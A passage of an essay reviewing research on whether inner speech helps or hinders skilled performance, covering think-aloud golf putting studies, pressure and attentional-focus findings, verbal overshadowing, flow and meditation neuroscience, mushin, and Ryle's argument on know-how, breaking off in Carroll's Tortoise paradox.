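Toner and Moran (2011) had come closer to studying ordinary thinking. They had 18 expert golfers putt in silence from 2.5 metres, and after the tenth putt of a series they asked the golfers to say aloud any thoughts about the task they were conscious of. The golfers reported only 39 thoughts in total, about two each, and the most common was "just look at the target". Toner and Moran took this as support for Beilock and Carr. In the same study, however, they asked the golfers to consciously correct a flaw in their technique while putting,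 and this did not make the putts less accurate.

Arsal and colleagues had 52 students putt on an artificial green. Half were skilled, with an average handicap of 4.4, and the other half averaged 23.2. The students putted from 101 cm and 203 cm, twice in a row from each new spot. On most putts, they said their thoughts aloud from when they picked up the ball until the club struck it. They practised thinking aloud beforehand, and the researchers corrected them if they began to explain themselves. Before some putts, the researchers added pressure by telling them that a professional would check the video for faults and that the best scores would win up to $100.

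The skilled golfers voiced an average of 5.97 relevant thoughts per putt and the less skilled golfers 4.08, the opposite of what the automaticity account implies. On longer putts, the skilled group's average rose from 5.58 to 6.37, while the less skilled group's rose less, from 3.93 to 4.24. The skilled golfers voiced fewer thoughts when they took the same putt a second time, but the less skilled golfers showed no reliable change. Pressure increased the number of thoughts in both groups, but only on the first putt from a new spot.

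The researchers also sorted the thoughts by subject. The skilled golfers averaged about one and a half thoughts per putt about strategy, such as the length of the putt or how hard to hit it, while the less skilled golfers averaged about two-thirds of a thought. Both groups had roughly one thought per putt about mechanics ("elbow inward"), with no significant difference.

Toner and Moran's golfers were about as good as the skilled group and faced a longer putt, so the cognitive control account predicts that they would say more, but they said much less. They had no training in thinking aloud, and they had already taken 15 putts from the same spot, so by then they had little left to work out. Arsal and colleagues found that golfers reported fewer thoughts after a single repetition, which makes this explanation plausible, but they admit that nobody has tested whether it accounts for the whole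 difference.

Several other factors could have widened the gap between the two groups. The experimenter knew which golfers were skilled and may have encouraged them to talk. Skilled golfers also know more golf terms, such as "break" and "pace", which gives them more to say about the same putt. They took about 22% longer over each putt too, but that can't fully explain why they voiced 46% more thoughts.

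A bigger difficulty is that counting golfers' thoughts doesn't show whether those thoughts affected their putting. The skilled golfers holed 73% of the longer putts, against 47% for the others, but they had also played for nearly twice as many years. The transcripts are good evidence that skilled golfers think when they putt. To show that the thinking helps, someone would have to prevent it and see whether the putting gets worse.

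### Pressure and the wrong kind of practice

Players notice the harm from thinking most when something is at stake. According to *explicit monitoring* theories, pressure makes people attend to movements they normally make without thinking about them. *Choking Under Pressure* describes a rival, distraction theory, in which worries about failing or being judged take attention away from the task. If distraction is the cause, the remedy for a golfer would be to think more about the putt.

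In an experiment reported by Scientific American, Beilock and Carr trained 54 novices until they putted well. One group practised normally. Another practised while listening for a word in a recorded list, which should have prepared them for distraction. The third practised on camera, believing that a golf professional would criticise their putting, which should have got them used to watching themselves. The researchers then offered money for a good score.

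Beilock (2003), in *When Performance Fails*, reports that the first two groups got worse under pressure and the third got slightly better. This supports explicit monitoring, because only the group that had practiced being self-conscious was protected. It also means that attention doesn't always harm skilled movement, since people who learned to putt while watching themselves could keep doing so under pressure.

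Lewis and Linder (1997) found that golfers under pressure did less badly if they counted backwards from 100 while putting. Counting is a form of thinking in words, but the words are unrelated to the movement, and they seem to have kept the golfers from monitoring their strokes.

Beilock's dissertation then tested arithmetic, where distraction theory explained the results better. Students had to judge whether the difference between two numbers divided evenly by a third, such as whether 51 minus 19 divides by 4. Pressure harmed performance only on the hardest problems, which required students to borrow in the subtraction and keep several results in mind. The harm disappeared after 50 repetitions of the same problem, when they could remember the answer. So practice made putting more vulnerable to pressure and arithmetic less so. Worry competes for the working memory that an unpractised sum needs,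 whereas a practised putt needs so little that some is left free to interfere with the stroke.

### Thinking about the skis or the feet

A much larger body of research seemed to confirm that performers should keep their minds off their bodies. In 1998 Gabriele Wulf and colleagues taught people to use a ski simulator and told some of them to focus on its wheels and others on their feet. Those who focused on the wheels learned better. A second experiment, with markers on a balancing platform, gave the same result. Wulf used the term *external focus* for attention to a movement's effect and *internal focus* for attention to the body. She argued that an internal focus interferes with fast reflexes that would otherwise control the movement. Coaches in golf, tennis, skating and baseball took up the advice.

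*Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (2021), by Chua, Wulf and colleagues, combined the results of dozens of experiments. An external focus had an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations for immediate performance (1,824 participants) and 0.58 for learning (1,274 participants). To test whether journals' preference for publishing successes could account for this, they dropped every significant result in favour of an external focus and averaged the rest, as a worst case. An advantage remained, and they concluded that no amount of selective publication could explain it.

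McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, point out that this only works if all the other results had an equal chance of being published. If researchers were more willing to publish a near miss in the expected direction than a result in the wrong direction, those other results would be biased too. They reanalysed the same data with several models of how results might go missing, giving more weight to the models that fitted the data better. The advantage shrank to 0.01 for performance and 0.15 for learning, measured by later retention tests.

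For immediate performance, the data were nearly six times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one. For retention, they were only 1.3 times as likely, so a small benefit for learning remains quite possible. The results also varied more between experiments than chance would produce, and an external focus may help in circumstances that nobody has identified. But it is no longer safe to cite this literature as proof that attention to the body generally does harm.

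The correction doesn't apply directly to the putting experiments, which compared attending to the stroke with listening to tones. But those experiments had only about 20 people each, and they come from a neighbouring field that is just as exposed to selective publication. A large preregistered replication would be more useful than another theory about them. Even a solid external-focus effect would have been little evidence about the role of words, because "focus on the wheels" and "focus on your feet" are both verbal instructions, and a skier can follow either without inner speech.

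### Faces, jam and riddles

Research on *verbal overshadowing* tests the effect of words more directly. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, and others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up, according to *Registered Replication Report* (2014).

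The idea is that a face contains more than anyone can put into words, so people who have described one rely on the part they managed to describe ("thin nose, dark hair") and neglect the rest. Other results from the same period support this. Describing a colour also impaired memory for it, but putting a spoken statement into words did not. In another experiment, students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Their ratings agreed quite well with those of expert tasters, unless they had first written down reasons for their preferences.

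By the 2010s, researchers suspected that the original effect was exaggerated. Many laboratories repeated the robbery experiment in two versions, and Alogna, Attaya and colleagues combined the results in the replication report. People who described the robber straight after the video were only 4% less likely to identify him, while those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16% less likely. In *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), Schooler called the results unequivocal support for verbal overshadowing.

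The results show that the effect exists, but it depends so much on timing that "describing a face damages your memory of it" is too simple. In the second version, people described the face longer after seeing it and closer to the line-up. If the description had permanently overwritten the memory, an early description should have been about as harmful as a late one. It seems more likely that describing the face temporarily changes how people approach the line-up. Someone who has just struggled to describe a face may also be more reluctant to pick anybody, which would reduce correct identifications without affecting the memory.

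Remembering a face isn't reasoning, however. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, looked for the same effect in *insight problems*, which tend to stump people until the answer suddenly occurs to them. They give the example of an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the doctor who sees the boy at the hospital says, "This child is my son!" The doctor is his mother. People who have assumed that the doctor is a man can't reach this answer by deduction.

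In the first experiment, students worked on six insight problems and stopped after two minutes on each. Some then wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword for the same length of time. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%. The crossword might have helped by giving students a rest, so the next experiment added a group that worked without a break. That group solved 51%, the crossword group 48% and the writers 37%, which suggests that writing hurt performance and the crossword didn't help. However, the writers were already somewhat behind before they wrote anything, possibly because they knew they would have to explain their approach.

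Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued that voicing thoughts slows people down but doesn't change the course of their thinking. Writing about strategy could be different, so Schooler and colleagues used Ericsson and Simon's think-aloud method in their last two experiments. Students thought aloud on three insight problems and three problems of similar difficulty that they could solve one logical step at a time. Thinking aloud harmed performance on the insight problems and had virtually no effect on the others. In the final experiment, the gap between thinking aloud and working silently was 35 percentage points on the insight problems and less than 2 on the stepwise problems.

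Schooler and colleagues explain this by how people reach the two kinds of answer. In a stepwise problem, people work on results they already have in mind, which they can easily report. For an insight, they have to retrieve something from memory that doesn't seem relevant, and they can't report or direct that retrieval. If they keep talking, they keep working on the approach they can describe. A 1937 study had found that people thinking aloud usually went quiet just before an insight. Ericsson and Simon assumed that people would fall silent when they had nothing to report, but a student who has promised to keep talking might not.

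The 35-point gap is probably larger than it would be for insight problems in general, since the researchers chose the three on which writing had done the most harm in the earlier experiments. Half the students in the final experiment received a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should look for another. Among these students, thinking aloud also lowered performance on the stepwise problems by 29 points. Schooler and colleagues suspect that they began searching their memories for a trick that wasn't there. If so, the effect of talking depends on how a person is trying to solve a problem, not only on the type of problem.

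### Do words belong between the movements?

The golf results suggest that words help with planning and correction, while the movement itself runs without them. Bergamin defends a version of this view, treating golf or cricket as a series of "micro-tasks", such as a single swing or catch, with gaps between them. On his account, experts think in the gaps, sometimes at length, and stop thinking when they act. Arsal and colleagues also separate the planning of a putt from its execution, and complain that Beilock's advice to experts to "just do it" could discourage thought in both.

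Some of the evidence fits well. Skilled golfers voice more thoughts about strategy, especially at a new spot, and fewer about mechanics. In a 1972 experiment, skilled pianists played unfamiliar music from a score while repeating aloud a stream of words they were hearing. They played about as well as they did in silence, so they evidently didn't need words to guide their playing. The self-talk sampled with beepers during the golf tournament must also have occurred almost entirely between shots.

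The tone experiment is of limited use for judging whether planning needs words, because the golfers had hardly anything to plan. They putted on an indoor carpet, over nearly equal distances, from marks they had already used. A putt took about ten seconds from first assessment to contact, so the tones accompanied the planning as well as the stroke. Accuracy should have suffered if planning needs words, and it didn't, but a fairer test would use a new putt on a sloping green. Golfers would repeat a syllable either while they read the slope or while they swing. The compromise implies that they would miss more only if they repeated it while reading the slope.

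Footballers' left feet are a problem for this view, because attention helped the players during the movement itself. Bergamin answers such cases with the example of Tiger Woods, who he says was still an expert golfer after he changed his swing but was no longer an expert at that swing, and needed to think about it until he had mastered it. The football experiment gives separate evidence that the players were less skilled with the left foot, since they were already more than a second slower with it in practice, before anyone told them what to attend to. Bergamin's answer would be circular if the only sign of mastery were that thinking does harm.

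Toner and Moran's results are harder to reconcile with the rule that skilled movement must run without thought. Their golfers consciously adjusted a stroke they were expert at without putting any worse. They had chosen the correction themselves, whereas Beilock's golfers had to watch for the end of a follow-through. An expert may know which part of a movement they can think about without disrupting it. The results for the novices who trained in front of a camera also suggest that performers can learn to combine conscious attention with skilled movement. The rule therefore seems too strict, even if it is sound advice for a player who has never practised any other way.

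The insight problems fit the compromise worst. They involve no movement, only the kind of thinking that the compromise assigns to words, yet talking made people worse at them. In the arithmetic experiment, planning and performance can't be separated, because working through the steps is the performance. Whether someone is thinking or moving seems to matter less than whether the work produces intermediate results that they can name and use. Subtracting 19 from 51 produces such results, but realising that the doctor is a woman produces none until the problem is solved.

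## What happens to verbal thought in flow and in meditation?

Performers who complain that thinking gets in the way often say that it stops on their best days. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi developed a theory about such experiences. According to Lee-Shi and Ley (2022), in *A critique of the Dispositional Flow Scale-2 (DFS-2) and Flow State Scale-2*, he began by interviewing rock climbers and artists, who tend to carry on through hunger, pain and fatigue. Painters worked single-mindedly while a picture was going well, then lost interest once they had finished it. He concluded that they painted for the experience and not the result, and he named that experience flow in *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975).

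Csikszentmihalyi's account of flow has nine parts, none of which is an absence of words. Three are conditions. For a climber, these are that she knows what she is trying to do, she finds out at once whether each move has worked, and the route is challenging but within her ability. The other six describe the experience. She concentrates fully, her actions and awareness merge, she feels in control, she stops being self-conscious, time seems to speed up or slow down, and the climbing is worth doing for its own sake. *The Man Who Found the Flow*, a profile in the magazine Lion's Roar, identifies the merging of action and awareness as the most telling sign.

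### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers disagree about what flow is and how to measure it. Abuhamdeh (2020), in *Investigating the “Flow” Experience*, reviewed 42 recent studies and counted 24 ways of measuring it. Seventeen of the studies left out enjoyment, which Csikszentmihalyi considered essential. Most treated flow as a matter of degree, which implies that everyone is always in flow to some extent, whereas Csikszentmihalyi described a rare state that a person is either in or not. A few classed a moment as flow whenever someone rated both its challenge and their own skill above their personal average, regardless of how the moment felt. If those two ratings varied independently, about a quarter of anyone's moments would count as flow, which is hard to reconcile with a rare state.

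The questionnaires don't agree closely with one another either. Wojtasiński, Tużnik and colleagues (2025), in *The flow experience*, had 140 people chase a red disc around a screen with a mouse over 20 trials. Scores on a new nine-item scale and on the older Flow Short Scale correlated at between 0.28 and 0.39, so one accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in the other. (The items of the older scale didn't hang together very well, which would have lowered the figure.)

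Flow questionnaires differ in how they treat thinking. On the Flow Short Scale, as quoted in Koivisto's *Experiences of absorption and smooth performance during flow*, people score higher if they agree that "My thoughts ran fluidly and smoothly". On another short questionnaire, they score higher if they report acting "without having to think". The ten items by Martin and Jackson (2008) in *Core Flow Scale* ask about feeling "totally involved" or "in the zone" and don't mention thoughts or words. A barrister who has just improvised an excellent closing speech could score highly on all three.

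Flow can also occur in activities that consist of words. Wojtasiński and colleagues mention that people can feel effortless control in engrossing conversations. Koivisto asked 400 people to think up unusual uses for common objects, and they reported a partial flow in which thinking felt less smooth than in full flow. People who felt more absorbed had ideas that were more creative, while people who felt that the ideas came smoothly had more ideas but less creative ones. So people can be absorbed in a task that takes effort, and they can be absorbed while thinking in words.

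The belief that inner speech fades in flow is therefore mostly an inference from the loss of self-consciousness. *Forgetting ourselves in flow* supports it by arguing that a task in flow takes up so much attention that people can't reflect on themselves while doing it, and that flow also rules out planning far ahead. *Reconsidering intrapersonal communication through an interdisciplinary lens* cites evidence that people have fewer thoughts unrelated to a task when things happen faster or they have more to remember. A guitarist in flow has probably stopped saying to herself "they can tell I'm nervous" or "I must ring the garage", which reduces her verbal thought, possibly by a lot. But this gives no reason to think that she has also stopped saying "bridge next", which is about the music she is playing.

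Abuhamdeh criticises a similar inference by some researchers, who had argued that people in flow feel no emotion because they have no self-awareness. He replies that people need self-awareness to recognise and label an emotion, but not to have one, and that babies have emotions long before they have a sense of self. Inner speech could likewise continue without the speaker noticing it.

### Letting go

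The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich proposed a mechanism that would connect flow to words more directly. In *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying the experience of flow* (2004), he distinguishes an explicit system, which handles knowledge a person can state and depends heavily on the frontal lobes, from an implicit system, which handles practised skills. He argues that flow occurs when a skill runs in the implicit system without interference from the explicit one, and that this requires a temporary fall in activity in parts of the frontal lobes, which he calls *transient hypofrontality*. He had earlier suggested that the same fall explains meditation, hypnosis and daydreaming.

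In *Neural Substrates of Spontaneous Musical Performance*, Limb and Braun (2008) looked for this pattern in six professional jazz pianists, who played a small plastic keyboard while lying in a brain scanner. In the simple task, they either played a C major scale or improvised using only its notes. In the harder task, they either played a memorised tune or improvised over its chords, with a recorded band in their headphones. The pianists played about as many notes from memory as when improvising (on average 755 and 787), so more finger movement did not explain the difference in brain activity.

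When the pianists improvised, activity fell across most of the outer part of the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan in steps and check what they are doing. In most of the pianists, activity rose at the front of the brain, near the midline. Limb and Braun suggest that the players were expressing themselves without their usual self-monitoring. However, they didn't measure flow, and musicians can improvise without playing well or enjoying it.

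Drexel University's *Your Brain in the Zone* describes how a team there led by John Kounios recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while 32 jazz guitarists improvised, and estimated where in the brain it came from. Each guitarist improvised over six pieces with recorded accompaniment, which gave 192 takes. The guitarists rated their flow after each take, and four jazz experts later judged the recordings. The team wanted to choose between two accounts of flow. In one, the default mode network, a set of areas that become active when people daydream or think about themselves, produces the ideas while frontal areas supervise it. In the other, known as *expertise-plus-release*, years of practice build a specialised network for the task, and flow comes when the player stops supervising it.

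Kounios (2024), in *Creative flow as optimized processing*, reports these differences between takes with high flow and takes with low flow:

| | High-flow takes compared with low-flow takes |
|---|---|
| All guitarists | Less frontal activity |
| More experienced | Less activity in rear parts of the default mode network; more in left-hemisphere areas specialised for the senses |
| Less experienced | No change in the default mode or frontal control networks; less activity in right-hemisphere areas specialised for the senses |

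The experienced players, identified by their number of public performances, also had flow more often and more intensely. This fits expertise-plus-release better than the supervision account, but it doesn't show that letting go caused the flow, or that flow improved the music. A guitarist who hears that a take is going well may relax and rate the take highly for that reason. Scientific American's *Brain Scans of Jazz Musicians*, which members of the team wrote, says that whatever readers create in flow "will be your best work". Experts did have more flow and play more creatively, but that doesn't support the claim, since they would presumably play better than novices in any state.

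*Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance* provides stronger causal evidence. Researchers passed a weak current through the scalp over a frontal area involved in control. The stimulation helped novice improvisers and hindered experts, as one would expect if control by this area helps beginners but interferes with skilled performance.

Other results weaken the case that lowered frontal activity is a mark of expertise. *Children engage neural reward structures for creative musical improvisation* found that control areas were less active when children with little or no musical background improvised. Their backing track made every available note sound right, so they had little to supervise. In *Music Improvisation Is Characterized by Increase EEG Spectral Power* (Sasaki, Iversen and Callan, 2019), 14 skilled guitarists showed stronger prefrontal signals when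 they improvised than when they played scales. Stronger EEG signals don't always mean that an area is working harder, so this result doesn't flatly contradict the scans, but it is too simple to say that the frontal lobes switch off.

### Control without deliberation

Kotler, Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues (2025) address a different puzzle in their theoretical paper *Flow and intuition*. They cite evidence that the brain's control networks are active during flow, yet people in flow act on intuition, which psychologists usually contrast with control. They resolve this by distinguishing what a person is conscious of from how the brain processes it. A violinist in flow is vividly conscious of the conductor, the string under her finger and the melody, but not of the process that turns them into her next bow stroke. That process can be automatic and still keep her playing under control, so letting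 go and being in control can be compatible.

They borrow a formula from active inference, a theory that treats action as a way of avoiding surprise:

Q(u) = σ(E − G)

Q(u) is the probability of choosing an action u. E is the pull of habit in the present context, and G measures the surprise and unwanted outcomes the agent expects from following a plan. The function σ turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. If an improviser can play either of two phrases with the same G, and E is 2 for the first and 0 for the second, she will play the first about 88% of the time. If she looks ahead and sees that the first phrase will clash with the next chord, raising its G by 3, its probability drops to about 27%. On this account, learned cues guide much of what a person does in flow by directing attention, and long-range planning has less influence.

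Neither term of the formula specifies whether anything is verbal. The paper's example of intuition is a person who senses that they shouldn't walk down a dark alley, often with the silent words "don't go in there". The judgement is automatic, and its result is a sentence. The example helps correct Dietrich's scheme, which groups words with deliberate control. Some inner speech may occur to people without deliberate effort, as the golfers' remarks about their shots did.

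### Reading words from a scan

Limb and Braun compared improvising with playing from memory, and the Drexel team compared high flow with low flow. Neither comparison separates playing with inner speech from playing without it. Frontal areas are involved in many functions, so when activity there falls, a player might be criticising herself less, planning less or talking to herself less.

Activity in the brain's language areas may not mean that a person is thinking in words. Limb and Braun measured more activity during improvisation in the left-hemisphere areas that textbooks associate with producing speech. *Creativity in Music*, a 2025 study of 16 jazz pianists, found that a brain state that included the language network was more common during the freest improvisation, though the pianists were probably not narrating their solos. In *Neural Substrates of Interactive Musical Improvisation*,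 Donnay, Rankin and colleagues (2014) scanned musicians who were trading short phrases. Areas that handle the grammar of language were active, while areas that handle meaning became less active. They suggest that the grammar areas process structure in general, in music as well as in language.

Researchers can learn more about verbal thought from a brain scan when they also know what the person was experiencing at that moment, as in the case study that combined a scanner with Hurlburt's beeper. Nobody appears to have done this with musicians in flow.

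### Meditation with and without words

Meditation practices differ in how they treat words. In *focused attention*, a person chooses an object such as the breath, notices when the mind has wandered and brings attention back to the object. The object can be verbal, such as a mantra or a count of the breaths. In *open monitoring*, the person notices whatever comes up instead of choosing an object, and some teachers recommend silently labelling it with a word such as "hearing" or "planning". The mind may become quiet, but neither practice requires this from the start.

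Some traditions describe states free of thought. The early Buddhist discourses set out a series of absorptions called *jhānas*. In the second, the meditator stops what translators usually call applied and sustained thought, meaning turning the mind to something and keeping it there. One discourse, the *Cūḷavedalla Sutta*, calls this pair the "verbal formation" because a person first thinks in this way and then breaks into speech. So the discourses do claim that the thinking behind words stops, but they are describing a withdrawn, seated state in which the meditator isn't trying to do anything else.

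In *Relationships between Self-Talk, Inner Speech, Mind Wandering, Mindfulness, Self-Concept Clarity, and Self-Regulation*, university students who reported more inner speech also reported more mind-wandering and more awareness of what was going on in their minds, which is one part of mindfulness. Students who talked to themselves more tended to score lower on another part, accepting what was going on in their minds without a struggle. These are correlations between questionnaires, and people are poor at estimating how much they talk to themselves. Still, the results suggest that whether more mindful people have quieter minds depends on which part of mindfulness is measured.

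In *Meditation experience is associated with differences in default mode network activity and connectivity* (2011), Judson Brewer and colleagues scanned a dozen experienced meditators, who averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice, and a similar number of beginners. Everyone did three kinds of meditation: concentrating on the breath, attending to whatever arose, and loving-kindness, in which they wished people well. The main parts of the default mode network were less active in the experienced group during all three, and that group reported less mind-wandering.

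The default mode network can be relatively quiet during inner speech, though people often take a quiet network to mean a silent inner voice. In the loving-kindness condition, participants were instructed to repeat short phrases silently to themselves, so the experienced meditators were deliberately producing inner speech while the network was relatively quiet. Its activity follows mind-wandering and self-absorbed thought more closely than it follows words.

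Giuseppe Pagnoni and colleagues came closer to testing verbal thought in *"Thinking about Not-Thinking"* (2008). They scanned 12 regular practitioners of Zen and 12 people who didn't meditate. Participants attended to their breath, but occasionally a string of letters appeared and they had to decide whether it was a real word before returning to the breath. The two groups did equally well, but after real words, the response in parts of the default mode network faded sooner in the Zen group. Someone who sees the word "garden" will normally think of the lawn, then the mower, then the neighbour who borrowed it. The meditators seem to have understood the words just as well but dropped the train of associations earlier. The groups were small, and people who can do this easily may be more likely to take up Zen, so the study can't show that meditation produced the difference.

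### People who say the voice has stopped

Some long-term meditators report that their inner dialogue has almost gone, both during meditation and while they work, shop and talk to people. For *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences in Adults* (2020), Jeffery Martin interviewed 50 such people for 6 to 12 hours each. Many told him at first that their thoughts had fallen away. As the interviews went on, he found that they could still think to solve problems and run their lives, and that mainly their thoughts about themselves had faded. Those who estimated the reduction put it at 80 to 95%.

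The beeper studies offer a way to check this. If inner speech occurs in about 28% of an average student's moments, a 90% reduction would leave it in just under 3%. Someone with that rate would show no inner speech in ten random beeps about three times out of four, while an average student would rarely show none. Even a small study could therefore confirm a big reduction across a group. The study would need samples from before the change, since some people already talk to themselves rarely.

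Until someone does this, the reports deserve some caution, as one of Martin's own examples shows. One participant lost his father and his sister within about a week and said over dinner that he felt deeply at peace. A colleague of Martin's separately asked the man's partner, who said he had been sleeping badly and had a poor appetite and tense muscles. The man may have sincerely reported what he noticed, but he evidently didn't notice everything.

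Practitioners' ability to converse without inner dialogue is less remarkable than it sounds, because most people don't silently rehearse a sentence before they say it. They find out how it ends by saying it, even though something in them has chosen the words and put them in grammatical order. A practitioner who talks fluently with a quiet mind shows that speech doesn't need inner speech, but she hasn't shown that she can do without language, because she is using it to talk.

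A quiet mind during meditation also doesn't show that people can do skilled work without words. Someone sitting still has no problem to solve, so the thoughts that fade are mostly wandering ones. Researchers have to study surgeons while they operate and chess players while they play to learn whether they need words.

### Mushin

The idea of *mushin*, or "no-mind", is supposed to join flow and meditation by bringing a meditator's calm to a sword fight. Its best-known statement is *The Mysterious Record of Immovable Wisdom*, a seventeenth-century letter from the Zen monk Takuan Sōhō to the sword master Yagyū Munenori. No-mind is a mind that doesn't settle on any one thing, so it can respond to anything. Takuan worries mainly about the mind stopping. If a swordsman's mind stops at his opponent's blade, at his own, or at the thought of striking, he will hesitate and his opponent will cut him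 down. Takuan gives the example of Kannon, a figure with a thousand arms. If her mind stopped at the one holding a bow, the other 999 would be useless.

This advice is about attention, and words are only one of many places where it can get stuck. Takuan also warns that a person who tells himself not to think is thinking about not thinking. The *Platform Sutra*, an older Chinese text of the same school, explains the related term "no-thought" as having thoughts without getting caught up in them, and treats trying to shut off all thought as a mistake. By these definitions, a swordsman could have a word pass through his head and still be in a state of no-mind.

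Takuan's account of learning fits Dreyfus's view of skill. A beginner who knows nothing about stances doesn't fix his mind on any of them. Then he learns where to put his feet and hands, his mind stops at each in turn, and he gets worse. After long practice he forgets the instructions and moves as freely as he did at first, but now with skill.

Writers have also compared flow with the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, or effortless action. *Control, Self, and Consciousness* takes the resemblance as a sign that the experience is universal. The standard illustration is Cook Ding in the *Zhuangzi*, who carves an ox so smoothly that his knife has stayed sharp for 19 years. He says that he no longer looks with his eyes but lets his spirit move. In the next part, which is quoted less often, he slows down at a difficult joint, and in Burton Watson's translation he tells himself "to watch out and be careful".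 In the Chinese, he only becomes wary, so this isn't a clear case of inner speech. But he does stop to assess the work when it gets hard, as skilled golfers do at a new spot.

These texts were meant to teach, and their stories describe how a master ought to be rather than what someone observed. Modern readers who already know about flow will also tend to find it there. The texts are therefore good evidence of what mushin means, but not of what people think while fighting.

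### Asking without spoiling it

People almost always report on flow afterwards. The guitarists rated each take once it was over, and Wojtasiński and colleagues' participants did the same after each trial. Players may have forgotten any silent words by then. Flow makes their reports even less reliable, because people can only report talking to themselves if they noticed it, and in flow they are said to stop noticing what they are doing. This loss of self-consciousness leads people to infer that their inner speech stopped, but it also makes them less able to tell whether it did.

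Asking during the activity has the opposite problem, because a player who stops to consider whether she is thinking in words is no longer absorbed in the music. Kotler and colleagues hold that reflecting on the process interrupts flow and harms performance.

Meditation researchers have partly solved the problem that reporting a mental state can interrupt it. In a 2012 study by Wendy Hasenkamp and colleagues, 14 meditators focused on their breath in a scanner and pressed a button whenever they realised that their minds had wandered. Pressing the button didn't disrupt the meditation, because noticing a lapse and returning to the breath is already part of the practice. The researchers found that the default mode network was active in the seconds before the meditators pressed the button, when their minds were still wandering. The method detects only the lapses that people notice, and it has no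 equivalent for a guitarist, who isn't supposed to be checking whether their mind has wandered.

A random beep would suit her better. It would interrupt her flow, but she would be describing the moment before it came. The Drexel team could have stopped each of its 192 takes at a random point and asked what was in the player's mind, which would have given it about 96 samples from the half of the takes with more flow. If inner speech normally occurs in 28% of moments and falls to 10% in flow, the high-flow half would contain about 10 instances and the other half about 27, a difference the team could hardly miss. But the guitarists would know that a beep was coming, which might keep some of them from getting absorbed, so the researchers would have to compare the flow ratings with those from takes played without the earpiece.

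## Can know-how be put into words?

A guitarist prompted by a beep at the right moment might report everything she was conscious of and still be unable to explain how she knew which phrase would fit the next chord. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge *know-how*, knowledge of how to do something, and contrast it with knowledge that something is the case, such as that the next chord is G minor. They disagree about whether know-how is knowledge of facts. If it is, someone could presumably write the facts down, but a person who read them might not acquire the skill.

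### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, set out to refute what he called the "intellectualist legend". According to this view, an action is intelligent only because the person first considers a proposition about what to do and then acts on it. Applied to chess, his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a move is intelligent only if the player first considers a proposition about how to play and lets it guide the move.
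2. The player considers the maxim "knights are stronger near the centre".
3. People can consider a maxim intelligently or stupidly. The player might pick one that has no bearing on the position, or misapply a good one.
4. The move is therefore intelligent only if the player considers the maxim intelligently.
5. If intelligence always requires a prior proposition, the player must already have considered another one, about which maxim to use and how to use it.
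6. The player must have considered that proposition intelligently too, which requires yet another, and so on without end.
7. Nobody could finish the series, so nobody could ever make an intelligent move. But people do make intelligent moves, so intelligence can't always depend on considering a proposition first.

Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tip he can think of. The opponent memorizes them and can recite them all, but he still plays stupidly because he doesn't see which tip applies to the position or how to use it. For Ryle, intelligence is a matter of how someone does a thing and needs no extra act beforehand, just as a tidy room needs no extra piece of furniture to make it tidy.

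Skill can still be described. Ryle thought it was always possible in principle, if not in practice, to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Izaak Walton did this for fishing, Mrs Beeton for cooking and Aristotle for reasoning, by drawing out principles from people who could already do these things. Ryle thought the practice had to exist before the rules, and that the rules mainly help beginners. Giving good advice also takes different abilities, so an excellent cook may write useless recipes and a poor cook may teach well.

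On Ryle's view, a reader could learn a perfectly accurate written account of a skill and still be unable to use it on a new problem. He describes someone who has memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed, a village between them, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley. Ryle thought people learn to use what they know in this way through exercises, examples and correction.

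### Opening a door without thinking about it

In an influential 1975 reply, Carl Ginet argued that someone leaving a room can turn the knob and push the door automatically, without putting anything into words, and still show that she knows the door opens that way. She acts on her knowledge of that fact without consulting it. If all know-how works like this, it could consist of knowledge of facts, and the regress would never start.

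The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the exchange that followed. Ryle's defenders can argue that a person has to *use* the facts she knows, even if she doesn't consider them, and that using them takes know-how. Jason Stanley answers that if using a fact always takes further know-how, using know-how should too, so Ryle's account also leads to a regress. Brian Weatherson revived the argument in 2017 without assuming that people use their knowledge deliberately. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot when reversing has done something intelligent, although she didn't decide to remember. Using the right fact at the right moment can be intelligent in the same way, and then it needs explaining as much as the action did.

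Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks much of this debate misreads Ryle. Some philosophers introduce a hidden mental state to explain why a response is appropriate. If they then say that the situation "triggers" this state appropriately, they still have to explain what makes the response appropriate. Tanney also doubts that "knowing how" and "knowing that" name two kinds of knowledge. She argues that, in ordinary English, saying her puppy knows how to sit when she tells him to is another way of saying he knows that he should sit when she tells him to.

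Ginet's door example shows that the regress can't prove that know-how isn't knowledge of facts. But it doesn't support the view Ryle was attacking, which matters more to anyone reading a transcript. If a chess player says "knights are stronger near the centre" and then plays a good move, something made her think of that maxim instead of another, and something enabled her to turn it into a move. This may have been knowledge of a fact that she used without stating it, or another kind of ability, but it isn't in the transcript. She could add a sentence about why the maxim applied, but whatever led her to that sentence and enabled her to use it would also be missing.

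### The Tortoise's notebook

Fifty years before Ryle's lecture, Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, had found a similar gap in pure logic. The Tortoise gets Achilles to write three statements in a notebook:

- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** Those two sides are equal to each other.

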